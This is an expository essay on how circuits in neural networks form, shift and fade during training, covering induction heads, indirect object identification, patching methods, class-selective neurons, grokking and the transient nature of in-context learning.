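# How circuits form, move and disappear while neural networks are trained

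## What a circuit is, and what one finished network cannot show about it

A circuit is a set of components inside a neural network, together with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one particular computation. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained network, what procedure produces its outputs. Researchers have described circuits for continuing repeated sequences, adding numbers, and picking the right name to end a sentence.

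A network's weights start out as random numbers, and training adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the network's errors on a batch of examples. Circuits form during this process without a programmer writing them, and they can later move to other components or disappear. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that most circuit studies examine one model, and often a single checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved at one point in training). This is snapshot analysis, whereas process-level analysis follows a mechanism across checkpoints, training conditions or repeated runs. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) likens the difference to that between anatomy and embryology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts developmental interpretability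 among its six research orientations.

### The parts of a language model

Most of the circuits discussed here are in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token position, it keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that initially encodes the token and its place in the text. Each layer reads from this list and adds its output to the numbers in it.

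Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. One part of its weights determines which earlier positions it draws on, or "attends to", and another part determines what it copies from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately, passing the numbers through simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Circuit analysis depends on being able to remove or replace one component's contribution while leaving the others running, which is possible because all the components add to the same stream.

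Developers usually train language models in stages. Pretraining uses a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Both stages change the same weights, so fine-tuning can alter a circuit that formed during pretraining.

### Induction heads and the name task

Two examples recur in this research. The first is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again, an induction head raises the score of "Lovelace". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at the position of "Lovelace" that "Ada" came just before. At the second "Ada", the induction head uses this record to attend to the position of "Lovelace" and copy that token. The mechanism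 therefore needs at least two layers of attention, and Kendiukhov treats it as the standard case of heads that work by composition.

The other example is indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this. GPT-2 small is an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score was 3.56 logits higher on average.

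To solve the task, a model can list the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that together do roughly this. Duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name-mover heads then copy the remaining name into the output. Unexpectedly, induction heads also detect the repeated name, using the output of previous-token heads.

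The last two classes are negative and backup name-mover heads. Negative name-mover heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to guard against confident mistakes. Backup name-mover heads contribute little until researchers disable the regular name movers, and then they take over the job.

GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but the task is still used because it has been studied in such detail. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task to study the sentences the model gets wrong, and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. This is well below 99.3%, but the 99.3% figure only counts whether one name scored higher than the other.

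### Finding a circuit and testing it

The oldest test is ablation, which removes a component's contribution to see what the network can no longer do. Something has to replace the missing numbers, so an ablation result always describes the effect of one particular replacement, and the choice matters. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used the head's mean activity over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the information that a name is present but removes the information about which name it is. In image networks, however, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that setting a unit to its mean did more damage than setting it to zero, and they used zeros.

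Activation patching makes the replacement more informative. The researcher prepares a clean input, on which the model gives the right answer, and a corrupted input that differs in the relevant detail, such as the names in a sentence. After running the model on both, the researcher repeats the corrupted run but replaces one component's activity with its activity from the clean run. If the right answer returns, that component carried enough information to restore it. Patching corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether the model needs the component.

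Wang and colleagues refined this into path patching, which changes what a component sends along chosen routes only. This separates the component's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They worked backwards from the output and found that three heads in the late layers pushed most strongly towards the right name. On average, these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on that name. In a test of what the heads copy, the name a head attended to was among its top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the earlier heads that influenced those three.

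Done by hand, this takes a lot of labour, and done exhaustively it takes a lot of computing. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges (connections between components) by the count in Hanna and colleagues' *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), and exact patching needs a separate run for each. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which measure how much a small change at one place would change the final result. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ the score is

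$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted input, and $\nabla_v L$ is the sensitivity of the performance measure $L$ to the input of $v$.

The estimate fails where a component has saturated. For example, a unit's output might rise with its input up to 1 and then stay flat. If its input is 3 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run, corrupting the input changes the output by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge as irrelevant. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), which uses circuit discovery to edit what language models know, warns that such errors produce broken circuits that lack key intermediate parts.

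Hanna and colleagues address this by using EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradients at several steps along a straight line between the corrupted and the clean input, instead of using the gradient at one point. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the line and 0 over the rest, so the average is one third. Multiplying this by the difference of 3 gives 1, the true effect. In real networks, EAP-IG only approximates the effect. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring edges as a candidate circuit, which then has to pass a direct test.

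### Faithfulness and overlap

The direct test runs the candidate circuit on clean inputs while everything outside it receives corrupted activity. Faithfulness is the share of the full network's performance that the circuit recovers by itself:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{circuit} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Here, "clean" and "corrupted" are the whole network's scores on the two kinds of input. On the name task, the score is the logit difference between the names. If the whole network scores 4 on clean inputs and −1 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone scores 3.25, faithfulness is (3.25 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.85.

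A circuit can have high faithfulness and still be incomplete. Backup name movers do almost nothing while the regular name movers work, so a circuit can omit them and lose almost no faithfulness, but they matter a great deal for understanding what happens after damage. Leaving out the negative name movers could even make a circuit perform better on the task than the whole network. For such reasons, Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness (the circuit contains everything the network uses for the task) and minimality (it contains nothing irrelevant). Their circuit failed the hardest of these tests.

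Researchers often compare two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 20-head circuits with 10 heads in common contain 30 different heads in total, so their overlap is one third. That is far more than expected by chance if the heads are drawn from a set of 144. Two random sets of 20 would share about 20 × 20 / 144 ≈ 2.8 heads on average, an overlap of roughly 0.07.

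Overlap between circuits is easy to compute, but it can mislead. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits from plain EAP shared most of their components with circuits that earlier researchers had established by direct intervention, yet were less faithful than the EAP-IG circuits. A few missing edges can break a computation. Low overlap between two checkpoints shows that the list of heads has changed, but not whether the new heads do the same thing as the old ones. Heads and neurons may also be the wrong components to count. Engineers designed them, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that they are not the natural units of what a network computes.

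### What the finished network leaves out

All of these methods work on a single set of weights. The argument that this is often not enough takes its name from *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn. She compares interpretability research to biology before Darwin, when people explained an animal's traits by telling a plausible story about their purpose. She argues that researchers do something similar when they find a striking pattern in a finished model and infer what it is for.

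Evolutionary biology offers several other explanations for a trait. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a by-product that never had a use. It may have been a precondition for something that came later, as light-sensitive cells were for the eye, or it may be weak because a competing trait took over its function. Training could leave traces of each kind. Language models behave much like tables of word-sequence frequencies early in training and show richer linguistic patterns only later, so structure that forms early could easily remain after it stops being useful.

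Ablation and patching often show what a component does, but Saphra worries that an intervention also pushes the network into internal states that training never prepared it for, where it may behave erratically for reasons unrelated to its normal operation. The final weights are even less informative about a component's origin. Language models tend to give nearby representations to words that are close on a sentence's syntax tree. This could mean that the model groups words hierarchically, but plain co-occurrence would produce the same pattern, because a syntactic unit such as "football match" can also be a frequent pair. Saphra finds the hierarchical explanation more credible for some models because, during training, they learn local relations early and learn long-distance ones more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases.

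Her own group came close to making the mistake. They had trained text classifiers repeatedly and found that the results fell into clusters that generalised differently. Training might have been leading to different outcomes, or some runs might just have been slower to reach the same one. The group could not tell which from the final models alone. Intermediate checkpoints showed some runs moving deeper into their cluster while others crossed to the better one.

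Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, turn this into a research programme. They describe models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and argue that a science of AI should ask why a model developed a behaviour as well as how it produces it. Progress would mean being able to predict a property from the training set-up, then to correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably yields the property. They also discuss two existing tools, sparse autoencoders (auxiliary networks that split a model's activity into more readable features) and saliency maps (which mark the parts of an input that an output depends on). Both give plausible interpretations even of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing, a problem that someone who looks only at the trained model cannot notice.

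A single checkpoint cannot show how long a circuit has existed or what another round of training would do to it. A circuit in the last checkpoint may have been stable for most of training or may have appeared shortly before the end.

### Class-selective neurons

One mechanism has gone through the whole cycle, from promising discovery to apparent irrelevance to an explanation in terms of training. In networks that classify images, many neurons respond strongly to one class, say spaniels, and weakly to the rest. The usual measure is the class selectivity index,

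$$SI = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the neuron's average activity for its favourite class and $\mu_{-max}$ its average over all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for spaniels and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. One that responds to spaniels alone scores 1, and one that treats all classes alike scores 0.

A neuron that responds to spaniels is appealing because it is easy to label. Researchers did much work on visualising such neurons and using them to explain how a network works. A much-cited "sentiment neuron" in a text model raised hopes of doing the same for language.

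Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter by silencing units one at a time in trained networks and comparing the damage to performance with each unit's selectivity. In small networks that read handwritten digits, the two were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.095). In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the correlation was −0.428, meaning that silencing more selective units tended to do less damage.

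If several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them does little, even if the network depends heavily on that information. Ablating a finished network also cannot show whether it had to learn selective neurons in the first place. To address these limits, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the training objective that penalised or rewarded selectivity across all units, and repeated each setting 20 times. Penalising selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2% in ResNet18, a mid-sized image network, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset. On CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2% in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made every network perform worse.

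By then there was fairly strong evidence from finished networks of a puzzling result, that networks reliably produce class-selective neurons they do not need and might do better without. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, asked when these neurons appear. They trained ResNet-50, a larger image network, ten times on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and measured selectivity after each epoch. It rose sharply during the first epoch. In the early and middle layers it then fell quickly over the next few epochs and levelled off, so earlier researchers had found only the remainder of a much larger early population in finished networks. In the last block of layers, selectivity stayed high and remained important throughout training, as one would expect so close to the network's output.

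Silencing selective neurons in the early and middle layers did more harm in the first epochs than later, though the difference was faint in one of the three blocks. Silencing random neurons did more harm than silencing selective ones at every stage. Stronger evidence comes from penalizing selectivity starting at different epochs. A heavy penalty from the beginning of training lowered accuracy for as long as it stayed on, while the same penalty from epoch 5 onward made almost no difference. Further runs narrowed the sensitive period to the first epoch, because a penalty starting at epoch 1, right after it, was also harmless. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted an early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover.

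Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons in finished networks are vestiges of a period when they were necessary. I think the evidence supports "useful" better than "necessary". Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity throughout training, including the first epoch, and some of their networks improved. In ResNet-50, a mild penalty from the start did no visible harm, though stronger ones did. A heavy penalty on a newly initialised network may also disrupt learning in some way other than by removing selective neurons. Ranadive and colleagues say they do not know how early selectivity helps, but they suggest that the network is nearly linear at first, so later layers can use crude class signals from earlier ones as a shortcut. Early and late layers are highly similar in the first epochs, which fits this suggestion but does not prove it. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers,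 and Ranadive and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to language.

Even on the cautious reading, the case supports Saphra's argument. Ablating the neurons in the finished network correctly showed that they were no longer needed, but it could not show why they existed or that they had mattered in the first epoch.

### When the final weights are enough

For some purposes, however, studying the finished network is enough. A model's final weights produce every output, and their history has no further influence, so a company can check whether a model will leak private data without knowing how it was trained. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring, auditing and control among the practical aims of interpretability, and an audit of one fixed model needs a well-tested account of the final circuit. Saphra herself concedes that some claims, such as that a neuron fires in the presence of a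 certain property, need no training history. She also grants that watching training is no substitute for intervening, since causal claims always need experiments.

A broader version of the objection is that engineering does not need developmental theory at all. Large experiments, benchmarks and repairs after training have produced systems that work, and many people in safety research think they cannot wait for deeper understanding when the systems are already in use.

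Biderman and colleagues do not dispute that such methods have had successes, but argue that the methods optimise "locally and opaquely". In their view, the methods give no warning of failures, their repairs do not reliably generalise, and what works at one scale is a poor guide to what works at the next. They attribute recurring safety failures, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), to the habit of patching models after training, and they want a science of training to supplement the patches.

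This argument is persuasive as a reply to the engineer who will build the next model, but less so as a reply to the auditor. If the weights stay fixed, a causal test on them is better evidence than any account of how they formed, and training history mainly helps by suggesting what to test for, such as a leftover or a dormant backup. Training history matters more once somebody fine-tunes the model, trains a successor or repeats the run, because the claim then has to hold for weights that nobody has examined. Many claims about circuits extend to such weights, if only implicitly. For example, "Language models solve the name task by striking out the repeated name" covers every model anyone might train, whereas "GPT-2 small solves the name task with these 26 heads" covers only one set of weights.

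To say that a mechanism survives a change in the weights can mean three different things, and the experiments on training bear on them unequally:

- Does the behaviour persist? The model still completes the sentence with "Mary".
- Does the algorithm persist? It still gets there by detecting the repeated name and suppressing it, and has not switched to some other rule that happens to give the same answer.
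- Do the same components carry it? The heads that moved the name before are the heads that move it now.

Accuracy on the task is evidence only about behaviour, and overlap is evidence only about components. The algorithm is the hardest to establish because it requires new causal tests on the changed model. The answers to these questions do differ in practice. Biderman and colleagues cite work on checkpoints in which the algorithm outlasted the components that ran it, and work on repeated runs in which the layers doing a given job differed with the seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices).

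## Small networks in which circuits were watched forming and dying

Researchers can most easily tell a network's behaviour, algorithm and components apart when the network is so small that they can work out nearly everything it does. The best-studied case is a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 comes to 7. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so a researcher can train the network on some of them and test it on all the others.

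On tasks like this, a network often answers all its training questions correctly early on but does little better than chance on unseen ones. After thousands more steps with no apparent change, its accuracy on the unseen questions rises quickly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. It became a standard case for studying how one circuit takes over from another.

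### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of what such a network learns. They trained on 30% of the questions, about 3,830, for 40,000 epochs. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the error. Test accuracy rose after about 10,000 epochs.

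Working from the finished weights, they found that the network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, the number $a$ corresponds to the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and the wrap-around at 113 comes for free, because a full turn leads back to the starting point. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which converts each token into a list of numbers, represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of their angles.
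2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the sum, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the two angles.
3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output weights compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and add up the results for several frequencies.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, but one frequency alone would separate the candidates poorly. With only $k$ = 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

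The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. The formula with five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits considerably raised the loss (the error that training tries to reduce), while keeping only the five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the sine and cosine directions of the five frequencies from the MLP layer's activity, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

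### Why accuracy jumps late

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could measure the general circuit separately from everything else in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that are causally linked to a sudden change in behaviour and change fairly smoothly before it. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five frequencies are kept in its logits, which shows how well the general circuit would do alone. Excluded loss is the error on the training questions when only those five frequencies are removed, which shows how well the network would do by memorisation alone.

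These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network answers every training question correctly but still fails on questions outside the training set, so the ordinary training and test curves are flat. Meanwhile, its training answers depend increasingly on the general circuit, so excluded loss rises. The circuit is in place well before test performance jumps.

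Accuracy on unseen questions jumps only after cleanup because the weights that memorised the training questions also affect the answers to unseen ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis from modular addition to other mathematical groups, attributes the delay to this noise from the memorised solution. In an invented example, the general circuit adds 3 to the score of the right answer to an unseen question, while the remains of memorisation add 5 to the score of a wrong one. The network gets the question wrong, and still does when the general circuit's contribution grows to 4. When weight decay has cut the noise from 5 to 3.9, the network gets it right. If this happens for most unseen questions at about the same time, accuracy jumps even though both contributions changed gradually.

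So the phase transition here is one of behaviour, and most of the structural change came before it. Nanda and colleagues could use the two measures only to explain a transition after it had happened, because calculating them requires the final network's frequencies, which vary between runs. They acknowledge that they could not predict when a transition would happen.

### A competition between two solutions

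The total size of the weights fell during circuit formation and more steeply during cleanup, and networks in this set-up never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (any pressure towards simpler or smaller solutions). This suggested that weight decay was the cause of grokking. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a testable theory in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

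During training, the network minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}$ is the prediction error, $\lVert\theta\rVert$ the overall size of the weights and $\alpha$ the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, the prediction error can fall further if the network becomes more confident, which takes larger logits and so larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. If two circuits both answer the training questions, the total loss is lower when more of the weight goes to the efficient one.

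On this account, grokking requires three conditions. The network must have a general circuit as well as a memorising one, the general circuit must be more efficient, and it must be learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues built a simulation with two fixed lookup tables in place of the circuits and a few adjustable weights to scale them. It produced grokking when all three conditions held. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell, and when both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell without a delay. The simulation shows that the three conditions are sufficient for grokking, but not that real networks meet them.

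The theory can be tested by varying the size of the training set. A general circuit already handles any new example, so its efficiency should stay the same as the set grows. A memorising circuit has to store each added example, so it should become less efficient. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size.

In an invented example, the general solution needs 100 units of weight and memorising needs 0.5 units per training example. Memorising 1,000 examples therefore needs 500 units, and the two solutions need the same weight at 200 examples. If a researcher continues training a grokked network on only 150 of the same examples, memorising needs just 75 units, so memorisation should come back even though the general solution still fits every remaining example.

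Varma and colleagues first measured directly how much weight networks needed to produce the same logits. In networks trained on random labels, which can only be memorized, this amount increased as the dataset grew. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit needed the same amount at every dataset size. Results varied a lot between seeds, probably because some sets of frequencies need less weight than others.

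Then they tested the reversal, which they call ungrokking. They took networks trained on the full set of additions and continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 questions, with ten seeds for each of seven sizes. Accuracy on the training questions stayed perfect. Accuracy on the other questions stayed high with the larger subsets and collapsed with the smallest. The subset size at which it collapsed was nearly the same whatever the strength of weight decay. The theory had predicted this, because weight decay penalizes weight in both circuits at the same rate. Ungrokking also occurred in other modular arithmetic and symmetry-group tasks, and in most of them the subset size at which accuracy collapsed again did not depend on weight decay.

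The ungrokking runs are good evidence that the amount of data can determine which circuit drives the output, but weaker evidence about what remains in the weights. Across these runs, the ratio between the trigonometric and the memorising contribution to the correct logit changed by six orders of magnitude with dataset size. With the smallest datasets, the trigonometric part had almost no influence, which would count as disuse. Establishing erasure would also require showing that the network could not reactivate the old circuit and had to relearn it.

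Near the critical size, the theory allows a network either to settle on one circuit or to keep a mixture and generalise only partly. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples to see whether the second outcome, called semi-grokking, happens. At least six ended with clearly partial generalisation, one of them at a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and Varma and colleagues suspect that many of the six would have done the same with longer training. The evidence for semi-grokking is therefore much weaker than the evidence for ungrokking.

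In the same runs, a network that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, while networks that had already grokked kept about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. A general circuit can evidently survive on less data than a new network needs to learn it. Varma and colleagues conclude that the idea of one critical size is an oversimplification, since the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network learns.

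### What later work on grokking changed

Varma and colleagues considered the dependence on weight decay the biggest limitation of their theory, because Power and others had seen grokking without it. They suggested that ordinary training might favour small-weight solutions even without weight decay, but more slowly. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) identified rounding errors as another factor. As a network trained without regularisation grows more confident, these errors begin to affect the conversion of logits into probabilities, and generalisation stops improving. The errors begin later if the computer stores numbers at higher precision, and earlier if the dataset is smaller. Limited numerical precision may therefore partly explain why Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay.

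The idea of competition has held up better. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes training as a three-stage competition between reducing the loss and weight decay. The network first memorises, and in the next two stages weight decay removes noise and refines the learned features into a few clean frequencies. This is close to the sequence described in 2023, but it separates the memorising solution less sharply from the general one, because the later stages clean up features that the first stage produced.

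Researchers agree less about the role of data. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) builds on the critical dataset size described by Varma and colleagues. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) notes that most of what researchers know comes from either single dissected networks or models with millions of parameters, and it reports results for a transformer with about 12,000 parameters trained from many random seeds. It also finds that the training set has to cover a minimum share of the possible questions, and that this threshold depends more on the number of possible answers than on how the task combines its parts. *Grokking Explained* (2025) argues that the real cause is a mismatch between training and test data, such as when some subclasses are rare in training, and that dataset size is not essential. But its own experiments show stronger grokking with less data, and a small sample is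 more likely to be unrepresentative. Dataset size and mismatch are compatible explanations unless one is claimed to cover every case.

The algorithm has turned up in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to do modular addition with pictures and found grokking, periodic features and the same trigonometric identities. But networks without attention can learn modular addition in ways that do not use these identities, according to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024). *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that the grokking delay becomes less pronounced as the number of inputs to add rises from two to five. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that apparent differences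 between architectures largely came from unequal training settings.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues showed that the network uses sines and cosines, and Varma and colleagues showed why weight decay would favour them over memorising, but none of the 2023 work explained why training arrives at them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the choice from the training data, by examining which statistics of the examples dominate the early weight updates and how these strengthen one frequency in a neuron over the others. As of October 2026, researchers understand the finished algorithm for modular addition, but only partly understand why training produces it.

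### In-context learning that fades

In grokking, a general solution replaces a specialised one. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. Researchers had generally assumed that once a model has this ability, it keeps it as long as the training loss continues to fall.

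Singh and colleagues gave the network eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by one more to label. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the last one, so the network could find them and copy their label, which is in-context learning. But each class had the same label throughout training, so the network could also store the pairings in its weights, which the team calls in-weights learning. Both methods give the right answer on the training data. To distinguish them, the team tested the network on sequences in which two classes were randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1. Stored pairings don't help there, so the network can beat chance only by using the context.

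In a 12-layer transformer, accuracy on this test rose, peaked and then declined, while accuracy on a test of stored pairings slowly increased. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed that the model was losing an ability. An earlier group had stopped training the same set-up at 500,000 steps, before the peak, and so did not see the decline. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

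Making the network deeper did not stop in-context learning from fading. The decline was gentler with more classes, or with a moderately skewed distribution in which a few classes are common and many are rare. With a very strong skew, in-context learning never appeared. When word representations from the LLaMA language models replaced the characters, in-context learning also faded, and it did so sooner.

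The most effective remedy was L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights much like weight decay. At the right strength, it stopped the decline for as long as the experiments lasted, and the stored pairings faded instead. Too strong a penalty brought the decline back. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than storing thousands of pairings does. Varma and colleagues had already expected weight decay to favour the in-context circuit for the same reason it favours the trigonometric one.

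This leaves open why in-context learning fades without the penalty, since both methods solve the task. Singh and colleagues suggested that attention always mixes in a little of the wrong examples, so stored pairings can reach a slightly lower loss. They also had evidence that the two methods compete for the network's capacity. Wider networks kept the ability longer, although extra width did not consistently help when in-context learning was the only possible solution. Penalising the weights of the MLP layers, which probably hold the stored pairings, also preserved the ability, but penalising the weights of the attention layers did not. All of this evidence concerned groups of layers, and nobody had yet traced the attention heads involved.

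### Rivals that share their parts

Two years later, a partly overlapping team reproduced the effect in a network small enough to analyse in detail, with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) corrected the earlier account of what replaces in-context learning. In this network, it was context-constrained in-weights learning, as the paper calls it, rather than pure in-weights learning, which hardly rose above chance. The network had learned which label belongs to each character, but it could output that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character.

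A test with swapped labels shows which strategy a network is using. If the context attaches label 25 to a character that had label 24 in training, a network that learns from context outputs 25, and one that relies on the stored pairing outputs 24. Early in training, the outputs followed the context. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million sequences, but the stored pairings gradually gained influence and then became dominant.

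In-context learning here used the standard induction circuit, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. After the switch, the second-layer heads still attended to a label and copied it to the output. But the first-layer heads now attended to the current token instead of the previous one, so the second layer received different information about which label to choose.

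Singh and colleagues confirmed this by swapping layers between checkpoints. When they gave every checkpoint the second layer from the end of training, in-context learning rose and fell almost as before, except at the very beginning. When they froze the first layer at some checkpoint, in-context learning stopped changing after that. The change that caused the rise and fall was therefore in the first layer.

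The network kept giving the right answers on its training data, and the same second-layer heads kept producing them, but the algorithm changed. Anyone comparing circuits across training could miss such a switch completely, because the circuits at the two checkpoints could still overlap heavily. Modular addition is the opposite case, in which networks with different seeds run the same algorithm on different frequencies.

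Sharing also helps to explain why in-context learning appears at all if a rival strategy later replaces it. Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve, and its progress stalled for a long time. When they supplied a second layer from the end of the ordinary run and held it fixed, the network learned quickly. That layer might have been useful because of an earlier period of in-context learning, so they repeated the test with second layers from a run in which only the rival strategy could work. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into that run still helped. Earlier and later ones did not, presumably because the earlier ones were unformed and the later ones too specialised. Once the rival strategy had fully formed, in-context learning no longer emerged on data that permitted both strategies.

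The team calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition", a term from game theory. A small mathematical model reproduces it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\times\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Each letter is a list of numbers to be learned, the products are tensor products, and the stars mark the target values. The lists $b$ and $c$ represent the shared second layer, while $a$ and $d$ represent the first layer in its in-context role and its rival role. The last term penalises having both $a$ and $d$. The constant $\mu$ makes the in-context strategy slightly worse in the long run, because only a perfect $d$ can bring the product to zero. Because $d$ has 160 entries and $a$ only 20, $d$ takes longer to learn. In simulations, $a$ rises quickly with the help of $b$ and $c$, then returns to zero as $d$ catches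 up.

The model has so many adjustable pieces that its fit to the known curves is weak evidence for it, but two other results are stronger evidence. First, the simulation showed a brief setback in the slower strategy just as the faster one was nearly complete, and the team then found a similar dip in the real network's loss curve. Second, the model implies that in-context learning should last if nothing puts it at a disadvantage. In the original data, the matching character in the context was a different drawing from the one to be labelled, which makes matching harder. When the team made the two drawings identical, in-context learning lasted. It also lasted in a 12-layer network, though that comparison is less clear because the ability had not fully faded in the ordinary run either.

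### From toy tasks to language models

When restricted loss falls in these networks, researchers know which computation is improving because they have already written it down and tested it. This is rarely possible with checkpoints of large models. The results are therefore strong evidence that circuits can grow without showing up in the usual training curves, and that a useful circuit can lose its role while training appears to go well. Some parts of these networks are still not understood. Varma and colleagues did not know how their network memorises, so they measured memorisation as whatever the trigonometric circuit did not account for. Singh and colleagues could only conjecture what the first-layer heads compute after the switch.

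It is unclear whether the same forces matter in language models, mainly because their training data are so different. Nanda and colleagues' network was trained on the same 3,830 sums 40,000 times. A language model is trained on an enormous variety of text, much of it only once or a few times. On the efficiency account, memorising all of that text would be far too inefficient from the start, so there should be no long period in which a memorised solution hides a general one. Results from small networks support this inference. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and both dropped sharply together. Delayed generalisation may therefore be specific to small, repeated datasets, although learning can be sudden on larger ones too.

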